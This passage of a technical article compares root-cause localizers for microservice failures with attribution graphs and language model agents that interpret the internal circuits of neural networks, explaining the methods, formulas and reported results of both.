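# What Automated Root Cause Analysis in Distributed Software Teaches Agents That Audit Neural Network Circuits

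## What are service traces and attribution graphs?

Automated root cause analysis uses software to find which component of a computer system caused a failure. Engineers developed it for large online services, in which dozens or hundreds of programs pass work to one another and a problem in one program often surfaces in another. Much of it relies on service traces, which record the path that a single request took through those programs. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use a similar-looking object called an attribution graph, which maps the internal steps that led a language model to its output on one prompt. People read both in much the same way, starting from the result and working back toward its causes, and language models now do some of this reading too. No published study appears to have tested whether lessons learned on service traces hold for attribution graphs,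 so any such lesson is an inference that depends on how alike the two objects are.

### A small shop and its records

A small online shop might consist of three programs. The frontend builds the shop's pages. When a customer opens the shopping basket, the frontend calls the cart service, which calls the inventory service to check that the items are in stock. Each program runs separately, and its team can update it without changing the others. Engineers call such programs microservices. Real systems are larger. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark from test systems that include Google's demonstration shop Online Boutique, with 12 services, and the mock railway booking site Train Ticket, with 64.

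Now suppose inventory has a memory leak, a bug that makes a program hold more and more memory until it becomes very slow. Cart waits for inventory, the frontend waits for cart, and the customer waits for a page to load. The leak is the fault, or underlying defect. The failure is the shop's inability to do its job, and the slow page is a symptom, which someone can observe. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) makes the same distinctions.

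Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends partly on who is looking at it. In an example from Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, slow database reads are a symptom for the database's engineer but a cause for the website's engineer. The chapter defines a "root cause" in terms of repair, as a defect that, once fixed, leaves people confident that the same event will not recur in the same way, and one incident can have several root causes.

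To find the leak, the engineers have only the data the system recorded as it ran, called telemetry. It comes in three main kinds. Metrics are numbers that a monitoring program samples at regular intervals, such as inventory's memory use, which would have been climbing for some time before anyone complained. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run, and inventory's log might end with an out-of-memory error. Traces follow individual requests.

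A trace consists of spans, each covering one piece of work, typically a call from one service to another. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the format Google used, in which every span has a readable name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that triggered it. The documentation page *Traces* describes the same scheme for OpenTelemetry, a current open-source tracing toolkit. All spans of one request share a trace identifier, and the root span, where the request began, has no parent. A program can use these identifiers to reassemble the spans into a tree, even if they come from different machines.

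For one slow basket page, the tree might hold a frontend span of 3.1 seconds, inside it a cart span of 3.0 seconds, and inside that an inventory span of 2.9 seconds. Nearly all of the delay occurred at or beyond the call to inventory. This narrows the search, but a bad network link between cart and inventory could produce much the same timings when measured from cart. For the same reason, Google's chapter says an engineer needs to know a database's speed as measured both from the web server and at the database itself.

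Merging many traces and keeping only which service calls which produces a service graph. Here it is a short chain from frontend to cart to inventory. Its arrows show the direction of the calls, but in this failure the fault spread the opposite way, from inventory back up to the customer. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "propagation path" for the route a fault takes from the faulty service to the observed symptom. The paper distinguishes this path, which describes what happened in one incident, from the causal graphs that many diagnostic programs infer from statistics, which describe how services tend to depend on one another. A path can also include steps that don't correspond to any call. For example, two services on the same machine may compete for its memory or processor, and one can then slow the other down without calling it.

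A root-cause localizer is a program that takes telemetry and ranks components by how likely each is to have caused a failure. To test a localizer, researchers need failures with known causes, which they usually create by breaking a component on purpose, a method called fault injection. Pham and colleagues let each test system run normally for a while, injected a fault into one service, and recorded what followed. Their benchmark has 735 such cases covering 11 types of fault, including memory leaks. The correct answer is the service they broke and, at a finer level of detail, also the metric or log that reveals the fault. Top@1 is the share of cases in which a localizer's top-ranked candidate is a true root cause.

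### From a prompt to an attribution graph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position with many simple units called neurons. Unlike the services in the shop, which each do one job, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the active neurons explains little.

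Researchers therefore look for better units, called features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a capital city". To find features, they train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP that learns to reproduce its output using only a few active features at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. The largest had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

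With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the researchers can draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error nodes. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node, at its present strength, directly pushed another up or down. Each error node holds the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes can't be interpreted, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why.

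Even for a short prompt, the raw graph can have millions of edges, far too many to read. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes may still be left, many of them near-duplicates. In a prompt that asked for the acronym of a made-up "Digital Analytics Group", three separate features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one node, called a supernode. Making supernodes by hand can take a researcher an hour or two per graph.

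*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with a two-step question. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or it might have used an association between Dallas and Austin picked up from its training text. The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted the answer "Austin", but the Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

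An attribution graph describes the model with the transcoder built in, so it offers only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test that hypothesis with an intervention, in which they change one component and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals instead. Then they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because if the model relied on the shortcut alone, swapping the state features would not be expected to change its answer to the capital of California.

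This result came from one well-chosen prompt, but it has held up on a larger set. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 questions of the same form, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and ran them on a different model, Gemma-2-2B. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the features into supernodes, and in 97 of the 100 graphs it found one for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that supernode made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely. However, these are easy questions, and GPT-5 mini only had to group and name features, without following the edges. The method does much less well on prompts in general. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and the cases in their paper come from those successes.

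A circuit auditor is a language model agent that inspects a network's internal computation through tool calls and reports which mechanism produced an output. It chooses what to look at next, whereas GPT-5 mini had a fixed job here. The program that feeds the agent data and carries out its actions is called the harness. Language model agents that diagnose software failures also have harnesses.

### The two side by side

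| | Software failure | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| What is a node? | A span (in a trace) or a service (in a service graph) | A token, feature, error or output for one prompt |
| What does an edge mean? | One service called another | An estimated direct effect of one node on another |
| What needs explaining? | A failure, or a departure from normal running | Any output, including a correct one |
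| What counts as a right answer? | In a benchmark, the component that the researchers broke; in a live system, the defect whose repair prevents a repeat | Usually there is no answer key; interventions should change the output as the explanation predicts |
| Can the event be replayed? | A live outage, rarely; an injected fault, approximately | Yes, with the same model and the same prompt |

Edges mean different things in the two graphs. An edge in a trace records a call that took place, whether or not it contributed to the failure, while an edge in an attribution graph represents influence estimated on a substitute model. Three other differences affect almost every comparison between the two fields.

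People design, name and maintain services, while features come out of training without names. A person or a language model usually labels a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Labelling was mostly manual until recently, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes all earlier circuit tracing as dependent on ad hoc human interpretation. The labels can be wrong even for a subject as simple as arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The division into features also depends partly on the tool, whereas the shop has the same three services whichever monitoring tool its owners use. The same researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders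 split such concepts even more finely.

Root cause analysis explains a departure from normal, whereas a circuit auditor often has to explain ordinary behaviour. In the procedure Pham describes, a detector first learns what normal looks like from a period of healthy running, and the search for a cause begins when new data stray too far from it. The search therefore starts from a specific change, such as inventory answering more slowly than it used to. When the model answered "Austin", there was no fault to find, because the Dallas, Texas and "capital" features all worked as they should. An auditor can create something like a baseline by comparing two prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this to study how a model handles unfamiliar names, comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin. But the investigator has to choose the comparison, and a different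 choice may highlight different features.

Finally, researchers can rerun a model exactly and alter it at will, which nobody can do with a live outage. Sigelman and colleagues wanted Google's tracing always on because unusual behaviour is often "difficult or impossible to reproduce". Whatever the telemetry missed is usually lost. Engineers can restart a service or undo the latest release during an outage, but each attempt changes a system that customers are using, and the earlier conditions do not return. Fault injection on a test system helps only in part. In two of their datasets, Pham and colleagues repeated each combination of fault and service three or five times, but the load was randomly generated, so no two runs were identical. With a model whose weights are available, an auditor can run the Dallas prompt a thousand times and change one feature each time. This is the clearest advantage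 circuit work has over software diagnosis, but it has limits. The usual procedure holds the attention patterns fixed during an intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that some of the effects this produces on other features agree with the graph by construction. They put the most weight on changes in the model's final output.

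## How does a root-cause localizer turn telemetry into a suspect?

Nobody can replay a live outage, so a root-cause localizer has to find the cause in whatever telemetry the system kept. The simplest localizers rank metrics by how far they moved from normal. Others compare the routes of slow and normal requests, or pass suspicion scores along the service graph. Causal methods look for a component that began to respond differently to the same inputs, and learned models compare a new failure with old ones. Each method returns a ranked list of suspects, which is right only if faults appear and spread as the designers assumed. Most of the best-known methods date from 2018 to 2023, and much of the later work tries to avoid relying on one or another of their assumptions.

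### Ranking metrics by how far they moved

Deviation scoring compares a period of normal running with the period of the failure. Since metrics come in different units, it measures each one against its own usual variation. The oldest version, N-Sigma, scores a reading by dividing its distance from the normal mean by the standard deviation. A reading more than three standard deviations away counts as abnormal, and the metric with the largest score becomes the main suspect. *BARO* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) reports that the 2018 tool MicroScope calculated the mean and standard deviation from the latest ten minutes of data.

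This works badly if the alarm comes late. Some of the failure then falls into the "normal" period, where a few extreme readings inflate the standard deviation and shrink every score. BARO uses statistics that a few extreme readings hardly affect, namely the median and the interquartile range (IQR), which is the width of the middle half of the values:

score = |reading − median| / IQR

BARO ranks each metric by its highest score from the failure period, and each service by its highest-ranked metric. It monitors response times and errors to decide when the failure began. At each moment, it estimates how long the data have followed the same pattern, and a sudden drop in that estimate marks the start of the failure.

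Suppose the shop's inventory service, which has the memory leak, normally uses about 300 megabytes with an IQR of 10, and climbs to 900. Its memory metric scores 60. Cart's response time normally has a median of 0.2 seconds and an IQR of 0.07, and it rises to 3.0 seconds, so it scores 40. The memory metric correctly ranks higher. But if cart's response time had normally varied less, with an IQR of 0.02 seconds, it would have scored 140 and ranked above the memory metric, even though the leak was the same.

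The method therefore assumes that the cause deviates more from its own normal behavior than anything it affects does. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) gives a simple case where this fails. Suppose a service calls a backend *k* times in a row for each request, and each call slows by Δ seconds. The caller then takes *k*Δ seconds longer, but if the calls vary independently, the usual variation in their total time grows only with √*k*. Relative to its usual variation, the caller therefore looks √*k* times as abnormal as the backend, or four times as abnormal with 16 calls.

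Pham's remedy, called CIE, separates internal metrics, such as memory and processor use, from external ones that callers can observe, such as response time. A leak in inventory should disturb both kinds, while cart should only slow down. By default, CIE adds a component's highest internal score to its highest external one. A stricter variant takes the smaller of the two, so a component ranks high only if both scores are high. Pham proves that this variant ranks the true cause first, however much the slowness grows as it spreads to callers, provided that both of the cause's scores exceed a threshold that no other component's internal score reaches. Real systems often violate this condition because retries and shared machines can also disturb a healthy service's internal metrics. The separation failed in about a third of the benchmark cases Pham examined, and the model doesn't cover network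 faults.

A deviation score also can't identify a root cause that has no metric. Pham, Ha and Zhang discuss a misconfigured firewall that disrupts two services at once. BARO would rank those two services at the top, and an engineer would have to trace the problem from them to the firewall.

### Comparing the routes of slow and normal requests

Spectrum scoring came from software testing, where developers run many tests and record which parts of the program each one executes. *FDG* (2021), a paper on choosing test cases, describes the reasoning: a part is more suspicious the more often failing tests run it and the less often passing tests do. For services, traces take the place of tests. One widely used formula, the Ochiai score, is

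score = failed traces through the service / √(all failed traces × all traces through the service)

A service's score is the geometric mean of the share of all failed traces that passed through it and the share of its own traces that failed. The score is 1 only if the service was on every failed trace and on no successful one.

Suppose the shop records 100 traces, of which 20 are slow. Cart remembers recent stock checks, so it calls inventory only now and then.

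| Service | Slow traces | Normal traces | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | 20 | 80 | 20 / √(20 × 100) = 0.45 |
| Cart | 20 | 60 | 20 / √(20 × 80) = 0.50 |
| Inventory | 18 | 2 | 18 / √(20 × 20) = 0.90 |

Frontend and cart were on every slow trace, but also on most normal ones. Inventory was absent from two slow traces, but 90% of the traces that included it were slow, so it ranks first.

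This answer depends on cart reusing earlier stock checks. If cart had called inventory on every request, the two services would have appeared on the same 80 traces and tied at 0.50. Spectrum scoring needs requests to take varied routes, and it needs failing requests to pass through the faulty service more often than successful ones do. The survey *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* (2024) points out that the basic method also looks only at whether a whole trace was normal. It ignores each service's status codes and response times, and the response times could have broken the tie.

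A slow request that touched two services narrows the search much more than one that touched thirty, so *MicroRank* (2021) weights the traces before applying a spectrum formula. It calculates the weights with PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. The Ochiai score is still in use. *ORCA* (2026) uses a language model to repair faulty services, but it first ranks the suspects without the model, using an Ochiai-based score computed from logs, traces and metrics.

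### Passing suspicion along the service graph

PageRank imagines someone who surfs the web by following links at random and sometimes jumps to a new page. Pages where the surfer spends more time rank higher. In the standard version the jump can land anywhere, while personalised PageRank favours chosen pages. *MicroRCA*, a localizer from 2020, applied the idea to services. It looks for links between slow responses and heavy use of resources such as memory, and it needs no changes to the application's code. In the simplified form that later papers use for comparison, the walk follows calls between services and jumps mostly to services that look abnormal. The equation is

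r = (1 − α) P r + α s

Here *r* holds the share of time the walk spends at each service, and *s* holds the services' anomaly scores, scaled to add up to 1. The number α is the chance of a jump at each step. Some texts, including *PageRank Beyond the Web* (2014), instead use α for the chance of following a link. The matrix *P* gives the chance of moving from one service to another, usually in proportion to the number of calls between them. A program starts with *r* equal to *s* and applies the equation repeatedly until *r* stops changing.

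Suppose the anomaly scores are 0.40 for frontend, 0.35 for cart and 0.25 for inventory, so deviation alone would make frontend the main suspect. Let α be 0.2, and let the walk jump whenever it reaches inventory, which calls no other service. The walk then spends 22% of its time at frontend, 36% at cart and 42% at inventory, which moves inventory, the true cause, from last place to first.

It moved because the walk goes from caller to callee, opposite to the way the slowness spread. The equation in *eIRWR* (Khan and Farea, 2026) instead passes each service's score up to its callers in every round. With the same numbers, that version ranks frontend first. Direction may matter less in larger graphs, since Khan and Farea found that reversing the matrix did not explain the gains earlier work had credited to it.

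They make a similar point about "resilience", a factor some methods include because a service can contain a failure, for example by returning a stored answer when a call times out. If every service has the same resilience *R*, the factor only makes the walk jump more often, even though it seems to describe how faults spread. It multiplies each step of the walk by 1 − *R*, which produces the same ranking as raising the chance of a jump from α to 1 − (1 − α)(1 − *R*). With α at 0.2 and *R* at 0.5, the effective chance becomes 0.6.

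More frequent jumps help only if they land near the cause. In one simulated incident with 11,966 services, the faulty service looked only 82% as abnormal as one of its callers, and personalised PageRank ranked it 86th. Khan and Farea's method raises the suspicion scores to a power, so most jumps land on a few strong suspects. It also lets the walk stay at a suspicious service or go back to its callers.

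All these walks assume that faults travel along recorded calls, and most assume that busier connections transmit more of a fault's effects. A walk may suit an attribution graph better, because the edges there represent estimated influence rather than calls, but this is an inference, not a test result.

### Looking for a changed mechanism

During the leak, cart was slow, but it was working as it always had. Suppose its response time had always been inventory's plus about 0.1 seconds, and still was during the leak. Then inventory's slowness fully explains cart's. Causal methods search for a change like the one in inventory itself, which now took 2.9 seconds to answer requests that used to take 0.1.

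They use a causal graph, in which an arrow from one metric to another means that changing the first changes the second. In this failure the arrows run from inventory to cart to frontend, opposite to the calls. A metric's direct causes are its parents. For every metric except the root cause, the probability of each value given the parents' values should be the same before and during the failure:

P(metric | parents), normal = P(metric | parents), failure

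A program can test this by pooling the data from both periods and adding a label, *F*, which is 0 before the failure and 1 during it. If *F* still helps predict a metric once the values of that metric's parents are known, the metric's mechanism has changed.

Three well-known methods differ in where they get the graph and how they use it. RCD (2022) searches without first building a full graph. For each metric, it looks for a set of other metrics that makes *F* uninformative, and it clears the metric if it finds one. CIRCA (2022) takes its graph from engineers' knowledge of the system, then tests each metric against its parents. *CausalRCA* (Xin, Chen and Zhao, 2023) trains a neural network to learn a weighted graph from the metrics, including nonlinear relations. It then ranks the metrics by following the graph's arrows, without testing for a changed mechanism, so its answer depends on those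 arrows matching the path of the fault.

Learning arrows from data is difficult. If inventory's and cart's response times always rise and fall together, the data fit an arrow in either direction. A program can usually recover only a partial graph, in which some connections have a direction and others don't. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, a 2025 paper that introduces the RCG method, criticises earlier programs for filling in the missing directions arbitrarily and for ignoring the long period before the failure, when data are plentiful and there is time to analyse them.

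RCG learns a partial graph during that period. When a failure occurs, it checks which metrics changed and uses this to add directions to the graph's edges. If only one of two connected metrics changed, the arrow must run from the unchanged metric to the changed one, since otherwise the change would have spread. RCG then ranks the metrics by how much information *F* provides about each one beyond what its possible parents provide.

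The same paper shows how much a complete graph would help when there is a single cause. If cart changed, the cause must be cart or something upstream of it, which rules out frontend. If inventory changed too and has nothing upstream, inventory is the cause. In a large graph, this search needs far fewer tests than there are metrics. However, one wrong test result can send it down the wrong branch, and in simulations its accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. RCG needs one test per metric, but a single wrong result is less harmful.

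In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery* (2026), Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu handle the missing directions differently. They also start from a partial graph learned before the failure, which may be compatible with many complete graphs. Their program samples these complete graphs to calculate how probable each suspect is, without listing every graph or committing to one. They report that it works with little data from the failure itself.

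RCG's guarantees require that no unrecorded factor influences two of the metrics and that no effects cancel out exactly, hiding a real connection. The first condition is easy to break. If two services share an overloaded machine and nobody records its load, both will seem to have changed on their own.

Circuits pose another difficulty, although this is an inference and not a test result. A trained network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so no mechanism changes when an auditor compares two prompts. The idea would fit better if the auditor compared a model before and after further training, because the weights would then have changed.

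### Learning from past failures

Each kind of telemetry misses something. In the shop, only the memory metric would have revealed the leak early. In *Eadro* (2023), Lee, Yang and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying mostly on traces, which can't describe the whole system. Their localizer is a neural network that takes in all three kinds of data, along with the connections between services, and is trained jointly to detect failures and locate their sources. DiagFusion, also from 2023, converts the three kinds of data into a common sequence of events and feeds it to a graph neural network.

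Such models learn from failures that people have labelled with the correct cause, so they rely on the next failure resembling those examples. That is hard to guarantee in software that changes constantly. According to Pham's thesis, failure data are hard to collect and go out of date as engineers fix old problems and new ones appear.

A localizer can combine the data without training on labelled failures. *Nezha* (2023) also converts metrics, logs and traces into events, but it looks for patterns that differ between the healthy period and the failure, and can use them to locate a particular region of code. Pham and colleagues adapted BARO, RCD and CIRCA to all three kinds of data for their benchmark by turning logs and traces into time series, which those methods could already process.

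### Language model agents with a script

Since 2024, researchers have also given the task to language model agents, usually with a procedure to follow. In RCA-Agent, released in 2025 with the OpenRCA benchmark, one model plans the investigation and another writes and runs Python code to analyse the telemetry. The planner is instructed to calculate thresholds from the full data, look for readings that cross them, discard isolated spikes, and only then decide which of the remaining faults is the cause. According to the instructions, if several services look faulty, the cause is typically the faulty service furthest down the chain of calls.

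mABC, from 2024, divides the work among seven agents. One sorts the incoming alerts and another schedules the investigation, while others fetch data, follow dependencies between services or estimate how likely each component is to have failed. The agents vote on one another's answers, and votes carry different weights depending on an agent's expertise and past contributions.

Flow-of-Action, from 2025, uses standard operating procedures, the written checklists that engineers follow during an incident, to stop the language model from choosing its actions haphazardly. It retrieves a procedure that fits the problem, or drafts one if none does, and converts it into code it can run. Other agents suggest next steps, summarise the findings and judge whether the cause has been found.

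A script can carry the assumptions of older methods into an agent's reasoning. RCA-Agent's thresholds are a form of deviation scoring, and its rule about the last faulty service assumes that faults spread back up the chain of calls. In the shop, that rule selects inventory. It would also select inventory if the real fault were a bad network link between cart and inventory, and inventory looked abnormal for some other reason.

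## How does a language model agent turn an attribution graph into an explanation?

The choices researchers make when building an attribution graph determine what an agent can later find in it. At least six systems from 2026 use language models to explain a network's internal steps. Of these six, only *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) follows the graph from node to node. Three others sort the graph's nodes into groups, and the remaining two explain components that earlier research had located.

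### Building the graph

The method of Ameisen and colleagues starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The activations of the features at a layer are

a = JumpReLU(W x)

Here *x* is the network's state at that layer, *W* is a matrix that the transcoder learns in training, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

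Cross-layer transcoders make the graph shorter because their features write to many layers. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but if the original network really does strengthen the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the graph hides those steps.

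The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute. When it replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest tokens. The researchers therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. This model uses transcoder features instead of MLPs, keeps the attention patterns and internal rescaling factors at their values from the original run, and adds back the transcoder's errors, which become the graph's error nodes. Its output on that prompt matches the original exactly, although it may compute it differently.

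With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear, so each edge has a simple formula:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

An edge's weight is how much one unit of the source adds to the target's input, counting every route that doesn't pass through another feature. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The feature is active if that sum is above the threshold.

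Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for models with public weights and a website hosted by Neuronpedia for exploring the results. Neuronpedia has since added graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B that include nodes for attention, which the original method leaves unexplained.

### Adding up every path

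A direct edge measures only part of a node's importance, because a node can also act through other nodes. In a toy version of the Dallas graph with invented numbers, the Texas feature receives 4 units of input from the token "Dallas" and 1 from an error node, so its activation is 5. Each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the score for "Austin", so the edge from the Texas feature to "Austin" is 5 × 0.6 = 3. "Dallas" also adds 1 directly to the score for "Austin".

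To compare routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same target. "Austin" then gets 0.75 of its input from Texas and 0.25 from "Dallas", while Texas gets 0.8 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.2 from the error node. Let the matrix *A* hold these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then *A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ covers paths of three, and so on. Their sum is the influence matrix:

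B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The short form works because multiplying *I* + *A* + *A*² + … by *I* − *A* cancels every term except *I*. The series always ends because edges only run forward through the network, so no path can loop.

Each entry of *B* sums the strengths of all the paths from one node to another, and a path's strength is the product of the shares along it. "Dallas" influences "Austin" by 0.25 directly and by 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 through Texas, for a total of 0.85. Texas scores 0.75 and the error node 0.15, so "Dallas" has more influence than Texas even though its direct edge is a third as large as Texas's.

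These numbers also describe a random walk that starts at "Austin" and steps backward, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share. The walk passes through Texas 75% of the time, and it ends at "Dallas" 85% of the time and at the error node 15% of the time. Personalised PageRank, which some localizers run on service graphs, has the same structure. Written out in full, its equation *r* = (1 − α)*Pr* + α*s* becomes

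r = α [s + (1 − α) P s + (1 − α)² P² s + …]

Both formulas add up paths of every length. In PageRank, the chance of a jump, α, makes longer paths count for less, and the walk starts from all the services that look abnormal, not from a single output. A step in *P* usually reflects how often services call each other, while a step in *A* reflects an estimated effect.

Influence scores can be misleading in two ways. The calculation uses absolute values, so a feature that pushes against the answer can score as highly as one that supports it. It also rescales each node's inputs, so a node's only input gets full weight even if it is very weak.

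Pruning uses the same scores. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of edges by a factor of 500. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary. For one acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236 and one of 70% left 27. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) instead keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes to 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. Two agents that study the same prompt may therefore see quite different graphs.

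Reasonable evidence suggests that influence scores reflect what happens in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts, influence predicted the size of the effect on the output better than direct edges or activations did. For pairs of features, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72. But when the researchers disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged much more over the following layers. An agent should probably trust a short step in the graph more than a long chain.

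### Six systems and what they decide

Three of the six systems run a fixed sequence of steps: ADAG, from Arora and colleagues; the annotation method of Patel and colleagues; and probe prompting, from *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). The other three are agents. One is Circuit Oracle. The other two, which start from known components, are HyVE, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), and the system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026).

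| System | What it examines | What the language model decides | Does it follow edges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Neurons in an attribution graph | How to describe each group | No |
| Supernode annotation | Transcoder features in an attribution graph | How to describe and group the features | No |
| Probe prompting | Transcoder features in an attribution graph | Which test prompts to use | No |
| Circuit Oracle | Transcoder features in an attribution graph | How to search the graph to answer a question | Yes |
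| HyVE | Components of a known circuit | Which experiments to run and what they mean | No |
| Agent of Haklay and colleagues | Components of a known circuit | Which experiments to run and what they mean | No |

### ADAG: grouping by cause and effect

Arora and colleagues argue that labelling a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly gives too much weight to the words near where it activates. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they mainly studied, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

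ADAG instead gives each neuron an "attribution profile" with two parts. The input part estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output part estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Both cover effects that pass through other neurons, so ADAG draws on the network's connections without moving along them one at a time. (It uses the model's own MLP neurons, although the same steps would also work with transcoder features.)

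ADAG treats two neurons as similar only if both the input and output parts of their profiles match. It calculates a similarity for each part, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either value is low. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Only their input parts match, so they should end up in different groups. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

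A language model called the explainer then writes several descriptions of each group. Another model, the simulator, receives only a description and the prompts, and tries to predict the group's profile. ADAG keeps the description for which the simulator's predictions correlate best with the real profile. This tests whether a description contains enough information to predict the group's behaviour, which is a stricter test than whether it sounds plausible.

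Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups of neurons that people had put together for the Dallas question. For inputs, the average correlations were nearly equal, at 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the language model. For outputs, the language model did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. But the researchers used the same score to pick the best of the language model's 20 attempts, so the comparison favours the language model.

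They also ran the whole process on questions about capitals. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group associated with the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas" instead. Switching off most other groups one at a time had little effect.

A second study shows why such tests are needed. The prompt it investigated sometimes led Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, as the label would suggest. Switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced the share from 28% to zero. Its label had suggested the opposite effect, as had its larger contribution on versions of the prompt that produced fewer harmful answers.

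### Supernode annotation: grouping by description

Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest method that works. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. Next it assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly to existing supernodes. A final pass merges duplicates, moves misplaced features and drops supernodes unrelated to the prompt. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

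The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a supernode's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human supernodes and 81% with those GPT-5 mini made when it grouped only the top 50 features. In another test, which involved identifying the texts that activated a supernode's features, both sets of supernodes scored about 82%. These scores measure whether the members of a group fit its description, not whether the group plays any part in producing the answer.

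The capitals test is more informative because the researchers also intervened on the supernodes they found. GPT-5 mini missed the intermediate state or country in only 3 of the 100 graphs. In two of those, the right features were present but it didn't group them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. However, the method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position in the prompt, so it can find a Texas supernode without establishing that Texas came between Dallas and Austin. On arithmetic, where people already know a good deal about the internal steps, the labels were too coarse to capture those steps. Patel and colleagues have also used the method to screen 1,000 graphs for unusual ones.

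### Probe prompting: grouping by changing the prompt

One prompt is often not enough to tell what a feature does. Birardi and Paulo give an example from the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B. On the original prompt, one feature was most active on the word "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", but consistently just before "capital", the word it was preparing the model to say.

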